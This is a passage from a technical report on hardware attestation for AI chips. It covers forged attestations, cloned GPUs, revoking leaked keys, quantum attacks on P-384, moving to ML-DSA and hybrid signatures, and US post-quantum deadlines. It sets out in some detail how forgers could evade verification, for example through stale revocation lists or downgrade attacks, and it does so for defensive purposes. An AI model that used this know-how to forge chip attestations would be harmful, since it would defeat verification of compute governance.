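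This test can also expose false measurements, because the operator's software can no longer replace the chip's report. However, it covers only the firmware stored on the board, not the firmware that the host's driver supplies at each start. The operator could also install approved firmware before the visit, so inspectors should arrive without notice and choose the chips only once inside.

Honest operators have empty slots too. If 50 of the 10,000 chips were away for repair, a sample of 150 would have a 53 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors should ask for the repair record for any missing chip and, where possible, see the broken chip.

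*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes other evidence that needs no signature from an AI chip. Devices could intercept traffic between chips or measure a data center's power use, and governments could draw on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The devices still need development. Whistleblower programs could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about the fraud and how loyal they are. The paper focuses on operations that use thousands of chips for months, and such evidence would be unlikely to reveal one cloned GPU.

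### Checks against forgeries

The table assumes the forger has recovered a device identity key for the first three forgeries and a certificate authority's key for the fourth. The data center check applies to processors, not GPUs, so the equivalent there is a key from the processor's chain.

| Check | False measurement by a real chip | Clone with another GPU behind it | Emulator with a cloned identity and no GPU | Invented identity |
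|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public keys recorded at manufacture | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Earlier attestation keys for the same chip and firmware | May catch, unless the forger recovered that key too | May catch, unless the forger recovered that key too | May catch, unless the forger recovered that key too | Misses |
| One identity in two places | Misses | Catches if the original also attests | Catches if the original also attests | Misses |
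| Number of identities against sales | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches if the excess is larger than the number of silent chips |
| Timed calculation | Misses | Misses if the other GPU is fast enough | Catches | Catches only if no suitable GPU is behind it |
| Physical fingerprint recorded before sale | Misses | Catches in small tests | Catches unless the forger can simulate the chip | Catches, as no fingerprint is on record |
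| Report from the data center's TPM | Catches unless the forger can use or imitate a certified TPM | Catches unless the forger can use or imitate a certified TPM | Catches unless the forger can use or imitate a certified TPM | Catches unless the forger can use or imitate a certified TPM |
| Inspection of a random sample, with attestation on the inspectors' computer | Catches only unapproved firmware still stored on the board | Catches if the sample includes it | Catches if the sample includes it | Catches if the sample includes it |

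## Revoking and replacing compromised keys

When a manufacturer learns that somebody has copied a private key, it can revoke the key's certificate and sometimes issue a certificate for a replacement key. How disruptive this is depends on the key's level in the certificate chain. Replacing the key helps less if the attacker can obtain the new one as easily as the original.

### Intel's revocation in November 2025

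The TEE.fail researchers used a real processor's key to certify their own attestation keys and built a bot that produced fake attestations. Intel responded by updating its certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file that lists the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates. A verifier of Intel's quotes downloads the whole list and looks up the processor's certificate, whereas NVIDIA's verifier checks each certificate with an online service.

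The new list does not reach every verifier at once. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* tells operators to run a caching service, either on each host or centrally, which stores revocation lists and other data that verifiers need. A verifier that uses a copy from before the revocation will not find the bot's certificate on it and will accept the fake quote. For example, according to Intel's notice, the researchers had packaged the bot with a sample verification tool and a stored revocation list, and the fake quotes still passed when checked against that list. Intel told everyone who runs a verifier to make sure their list dates from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9.

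A revocation list cached on the host is a weak point if the host's operator is under suspicion. Intel's signature stops the operator from editing the list, but not from supplying an outdated one. A customer can prevent this by downloading the list directly from Intel or by rejecting any list issued before a chosen date.

Revoking one certificate affects only one processor, and its owner may be able to restore attestation. A security update changes an Intel processor's certification key, so Intel can certify the new key after the update. An H100 can't get a new key this way, because NVIDIA burned the GPU's device identity key into fuses. If NVIDIA revokes that key's certificate, the GPU can no longer pass attestation under NVIDIA's certificate chain.

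A compromised key still needs to be revoked after a firmware update changes it. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data center hardware, calls the update's effect on the old key "deactivation". The chip no longer derives the old key, but if someone restores the old firmware, the chip derives the same key and the old certificate works again. Deactivation also doesn't stop a forger who has copied the key from using it.

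### The cost at each level

If the leaked key belongs to a provisioning CA, the manufacturer has to revoke that CA's certificate, and every chip it certified then fails attestation. The chips' own keys may still be safe, but verifiers can no longer trust the signatures on their certificates. If the CA certified 100,000 chips, the manufacturer needs a new CA and 100,000 new certificates.

Signing the new certificates would take about 17 minutes at 100 signatures a second. The manufacturer should take the public keys from its production records, because a forger could submit false keys if the manufacturer collected them over the network. Delivering the certificates is harder. On NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, a firmware update could replace the upper three certificates, but not the adapter's own L4 certificate, which is write-protected. The manufacturer could instead publish the new certificates online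 for verifiers to fetch, as AMD and Intel already do for their processors.

Replacing a root takes far fewer signatures. The new root has to sign a new certificate for each model CA, and if those CAs keep their names and keys, every certificate further down remains valid. Updating the verifiers is harder, because no higher authority can revoke a root. Every cloud provider, customer and verification service has to delete its stored copy and install the new one, and any verifier that isn't updated will accept forgeries indefinitely. The software update that delivers the new root also needs a signature that the forger cannot produce, or the forger could distribute a root of their own.

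| Leaked key | What the manufacturer reissues | What verifiers must do | Chips that fail until the repair is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processor key | One certificate, after a security update | Refresh the revocation list | One processor |
| H100 device identity key | Nothing, as the key is in fuses | Check the certificate's status | One GPU, permanently |
| Provisioning CA key | A certificate for every chip below it | Check the CA's status and obtain the new certificates | Every chip that this CA certified |
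| Root CA key | A certificate for each model CA | Replace the stored root | Every chip, at any verifier that deletes the old root before it has the new chain |

### Why revocation fails against repeatable recovery

Intel's revocation worked because the researchers had only one key. To forge attestations again, an attacker in their position would have to obtain another key from a machine they could physically access.

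If a replacement key is on the same curve, a forger with a quantum computer can recover it by repeating the same calculation. This requires only the new certificate, which the manufacturer has to publish or the chip has to provide. If NVIDIA revoked and replaced a provisioning CA every month, Google's superconducting design, at about an hour per key, would let the forger sign certificates for almost the entire month. IonQ's slower design would never finish in time. But monthly replacement would require 100,000 new certificates each time, and it wouldn't protect the keys in the GPUs' fuses, which the slower machine has years to recover.

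A longer elliptic-curve key hardly helps. Recovering a key on P-521, the largest of NIST's standard curves for signatures, takes about 2.5 times as many gates as recovering a P-384 key, so an attack that takes an hour on P-384 would take about two and a half hours on P-521.

Revocation also requires somebody to notice the forgery. The TEE.fail researchers published their work, but a forger who recovers keys in private has good reason to hide it. Someone with a CA's key can also forge the responses that would report the revocation.

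### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A lasting repair needs a signature scheme that Shor's algorithm does not break. Hash-based schemes such as LMS are the easiest to understand. To sign a single bit, the signer picks two secret random numbers and publishes their hashes as the public key. The signer then reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash. To forge the opposite bit, an attacker would have to find a number that produces the other hash, which a quantum computer cannot do in any realistic time.

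LMS combines many hash-based keys under one public key. Each can safely sign only once, so the signer must keep track of which ones it has used. That suits a manufacturer who signs a few firmware releases a year better than a chip that signs reports all day. SLH-DSA, also based on hashes, doesn't require a record of used keys but has larger signatures. ML-DSA relies on a lattice problem instead, and a chip can sign with an ML-DSA key as often as with an elliptic-curve key.

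ML-DSA keys and signatures are much larger than those of P-384. In a NIST presentation, Regenscheid (2026) gives 2,592 bytes for a public key in ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, and about 4,600 bytes for a signature. A P-384 public key takes 97 bytes and a signature about 96. Switching from P-384 to ML-DSA-87 would therefore increase the total size of the keys and signatures in a chain of five certificates from about 1 kilobyte to about 36.

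The private key need not take up much room on the chip. According to an IETF draft on constrained devices, a device can store only a 32-byte random seed, from which ML-DSA generates the key pair, and regenerate the private key when needed. The certificates must still be stored in full because they contain signatures made by others.

### What software can change and what silicon fixes

A manufacturer can move the upper part of the system to post-quantum signatures without changing any chips. It controls the keys that sign reference values and revocation responses, and it can distribute new CA certificates in drivers and firmware images. The verifier's stored root is data in a program, so it can be replaced too.

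The chip's own identity is harder to change because it depends on fuses and permanent code. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source security design that manufacturers can build into data center chips. In a Caliptra chip, code in read-only memory derives the device identity key and the next two keys below it. No update can add a new signature scheme to that code. Replaceable firmware derives the keys further down, so an update could give those keys a new algorithm, but their certificates would still need a signature from the fixed levels above.

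Manufacturers also have limited ability to replace the keys that authorize firmware. The CHIPS Alliance's documentation for Caliptra's startup code lists a fused hash of the manufacturer's public keys, along with revocation masks of 4 bits for elliptic-curve keys, 32 for LMS and 4 for ML-DSA. The manufacturer can burn a bit to revoke a key covered by the hash, but can't add new keys. Any repair by firmware update depends on these keys. If the chip checks updates only with an elliptic-curve signature, a forger who recovers that signing key could install firmware that reports the forger's new identity key instead of the chip's.

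*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design where even the public key is part of the circuit. Thousands of small blocks in each AI chip would stop it from working unless they received a license signed by an authorizer. Hardwiring the key prevents anyone from reconfiguring the blocks, but it also means the key can't be replaced after a quantum computer has recovered the matching private key. Petrie therefore recommends giving different blocks different algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones, and adding blocks that use a secret shared with the authorizer instead of a public key.

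Spare certificate slots offer a partial repair for chips already in use. SPDM allows up to eight slots for certificate chains. The ConnectX-8 keeps NVIDIA's chain in slot 0 and lets customers put their own chains in other slots. In the Open Compute Project's draft, a data center operator certifies each device's existing key under the operator's own root when the device arrives. The operator has to trust the manufacturer's chain only at that moment. Someone who later obtains the manufacturer's CA key can't use it to create devices that the operator's verifiers will accept.

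This protection lasts only if the operator's root also resists key recovery, so the root should use a post-quantum scheme. Verifiers must also stop accepting the manufacturer's chain on its own. Like a registry of public keys, this protection doesn't stop a forger who recovers the chip's own P-384 private key, because the new certificate, though stored in a separate slot, is for the same key pair.

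### Two signatures at once

New chips can have both kinds of key from the start. Caliptra's designers put two signatures in each certificate, one on P-384 and one with ML-DSA-87. They kept the older scheme in case ML-DSA is broken. ML-DSA has been in use for much less time than elliptic curves, and the theoretical weakness that Anthropic's AI found in its mathematics in 2026 shows that researchers are still learning about it. A verifier that requires both signatures will reject a forgery as long as one of the schemes remains unbroken.

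| Verifier's rule | Forger has recovered the P-384 key | Forger has broken ML-DSA but has no quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either signature | Forgery passes | Forgery passes |
| Require ML-DSA only | Forgery fails | Forgery passes |
| Require both signatures | Forgery fails | Forgery fails |

Accepting either signature is the worst choice, because a forger then needs to forge only one of them. This mistake is easy to make during a transition, when many older chips have only one kind of key.

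An IETF draft on the change to post-quantum signatures describes two ways to combine them with traditional signatures. A composite certificate holds both public keys and both signatures. In the dual-certificate model, the device has two certificates, so an older verifier can use the traditional one and ignore the other. According to the draft, neither model prevents a downgrade attack while verifiers still accept traditional certificates alone. A forger would recover the P-384 key, leave out the ML-DSA certificate and present the rest as if it came from an older chip.

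The verifier therefore has to identify which chips should have two keys, for example by model or from a registry, and reject any report from those chips that lacks either signature. For models with only a P-384 key, it needs a cutoff date after which it accepts reports only with further evidence.

SPDM complicates this rule. *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), from DMTF, the industry body that maintains the protocol, explains that version 1.4 adds ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and gives each signature algorithm its own bank of up to eight certificate slots. However, a chip and a verifier can agree on only one signature algorithm at a time. To get signatures under two algorithms, a verifier would have to request a separate report for each and confirm that both reports describe the same chip with the same measurements. If it checked only that both signatures were valid, a forger could pair a false P-384 report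 with a genuine ML-DSA report from another chip.

### Who vouches for the new key

Suppose a chip has only a P-384 identity, and a firmware update gives it the ability to generate an ML-DSA key pair. The owner's verifier needs to learn the new public key, and the obvious method has three steps:

1. The chip generates the new key pair.
2. It sends the new public key to the owner in a request signed with its old key.
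3. The owner checks the old signature and issues a certificate for the new key.

A forger who has recovered the chip's old key can also generate a new key on a laptop and sign a certification request for it with the old key. The forger's request and the chip's contain different public keys, but both signatures are valid, so the owner cannot tell which request came from the chip. If the owner certifies the forger's key, the problem gets worse, because the laptop then has an identity that the forger can use without a quantum computer and that verifiers will trust long after they stop trusting P-384.

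Better certificate request formats do not restore trust in a device whose attestation key has been compromised. The sender signs an ordinary SPDM certificate request with only the new key, which proves possession of the new private key but doesn't identify the device. The Open Compute Project's draft puts the request in an envelope signed with an existing attestation key. The envelope also contains a nonce from the owner and a list of the inputs from which the device derived the new key. This stops an attacker who doesn't have the old key, but the new certificate can be only as trustworthy as the old key was at the time of the request.

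The owner can safely enroll the new key over a network only while nobody can forge signatures from the old one. If a chip enrolls in 2027 and the first capable quantum computer runs in 2030, recovering the old P-384 key in 2030 will not reveal the new ML-DSA key or undo the enrollment. The owner has to keep the enrollment record where a forger can't alter it, because by then a forger could create a P-384 signature dated 2027. The verifier must also refuse any later attempt to enroll another key using the old one.

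Nobody can be sure when that period ends. A government that built such a machine first might keep it secret, so an owner who waits for public news of a broken key may act too late.

After that, enrolling a chip requires physical access. A technician connects it directly to a trusted computer and records its new public key. At 10 minutes per chip, a fleet of 100,000 would take almost 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The technician also has to make sure the chip runs genuine firmware, since altered firmware could supply someone else's public key.

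Caliptra has a procedure for a closely related threat, an attacker who obtained a chip's fused secret before delivery. The chip has two 16-byte fuse slots that the owner can fill with new random data, called field entropy. At the next restart, the chip mixes this data into its second-level identity key, so the attacker cannot calculate it. The owner registers the new key and checks all later attestations against it. According to the specification, the original identity must not be the only evidence for the new key during registration, because the attacker may be able to sign with it. Afterwards, the owner should not accept the original identity as evidence for any other key unless the device repeats the procedure.

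The same rules apply when a chip is enrolled after its key has been recovered. Entropy added in the field would not help if the second-level key used only P-384, because the forger could recover the new key from its certificate.

### A new key from the fused secret

A forger who recovers a chip's private key does not learn the fused secret the chip derived it from, so the chip could use the same secret to derive a new identity key. The firmware would hash the secret together with a label such as "ML-DSA identity 1" and use the 32-byte result as the seed for an ML-DSA key pair. The forger could not calculate the new private key, even with every old private key.

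Hashing a secret in the chip's fuses to make a new ML-DSA key works only if that secret is separate from the recovered key. If the fuses hold the elliptic-curve private key itself, as they appear to for the H100's device identity, a forger who has recovered it can derive the same ML-DSA key as the chip. The H100's attestation keys may come from a different secret, but it is unclear whether updated firmware could use that secret for a new purpose.

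The firmware also needs access to the fused secret. Caliptra's hardware reconstructs this secret only at a cold start, uses it to derive other values and erases it immediately. Later firmware receives only values derived from the secret and from hashes of the firmware. An update could generate an ML-DSA key from one of those values, but the key would change whenever the measured firmware changed, and the owner would have to enroll the new key each time.

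Even if a chip generates a key that nobody else knows, its public key still has to be authenticated, because an outsider can't tell it from one generated on a laptop. If the manufacturer had kept the chip's fused secret, it could calculate the same public key and certify it without querying the chip. Caliptra's specification allows a factory device to generate the secret, in which case a copy might exist, but also allows the chip to generate it internally. A manufacturer that kept copies would have to guard a database from which a thief could calculate every chip's keys. It would be safer to calculate an ML-DSA public key for each chip at the factory and keep only that, even if the first firmware release doesn't use it.

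### Support in late 2026

The standards are ahead of the documented products on post-quantum signatures. SPDM 1.4 has included them since 2025. IEEE is amending 802.1AR, its standard for device identities, to add ML-DSA. IEEE's *P802.1AReg Support for ML-DSA* gives expected government purchasing requirements as a reason.

Caliptra's first version could already check firmware with LMS signatures, and a roadmap from the CHIPS Alliance (2025) places ML-DSA-87 in the 2.x versions. Manufacturers can use the design, but a given chip may not include it, and a chip built around an earlier version will not gain the new ML-DSA-87 identity keys through an update.

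Intel's attestation still relied on elliptic curves in June 2026, when its service page listed ECDSA as the attestation method for all products with TDX. Intel (2026) describes itself in its *2026 Intel Platform Security Report* as the first processor vendor to implement "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" in its platforms. That phrase could refer to firmware checks or other functions, so it does not establish that a processor can sign its attestation reports with ML-DSA. In 2025, StorageNewsletter quoted Intel's Ronak Singhal as calling post-quantum resilience a goal for "the coming years".

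NVIDIA's published examples and AMD's SEV-SNP chain contain only P-384 and RSA-4096 keys. Engineers from both companies contributed to the Open Compute Project's draft, which suggests interest but doesn't show that any product supports it. A buyer of a newer chip should ask whether the device identity key itself has a post-quantum version. A chip described as "quantum-ready" may use LMS or ML-DSA only to check firmware, which keeps out altered firmware but still allows attestation reports to be forged.

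US government deadlines give manufacturers a reason to add that support. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of June 22, sets deadlines for the most important federal systems, excluding national security systems. Within days, the budget office told agencies to plan a phased migration, according to Kelley's *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (2026). NIST (2026) published the final version of its transition report on October 27. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, including longer keys such as P-384 and RSA-4096, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). Users may keep using deprecated algorithms at their own risk until NIST disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After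 2035* (2026).

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| December 19, 2026 | A proposed rule that would make covered federal contractors follow NIST's standards, including post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030 |
| March 19, 2027 | Guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the cryptography in a product that software can check |
| December 31, 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment in the most important federal systems |
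| December 31, 2031 | Post-quantum signatures in those systems |
| After 2035 | No RSA or elliptic-curve signatures under NIST's standards |

The 2031 deadline applies to attestation because attestation relies on signatures. Agencies have an extra year for signatures partly because attackers can record encrypted data today and decrypt it later, but can't forge signatures until they have a capable quantum computer. This reasoning is too lenient for chips. An agency that replaced its P-384 chips on the last permitted day would be safe only if no forger had such a computer before then, and IonQ expects to build one large enough to break a 256-bit key around 2028. NIST warned that the deadlines "leave little margin", as Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*.

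The order does not bind a private company that rents out GPUs, unless the contractor rule eventually covers it. Such a company could still be running chips bought in 2026 well into the 2030s. If those chips cannot generate a post-quantum key, or the key is not enrolled in time, their owners will have to replace them or rely on something outside the chip. Governments could fit existing chips with the external monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe, once those are ready, and give the devices their own post-quantum keys.
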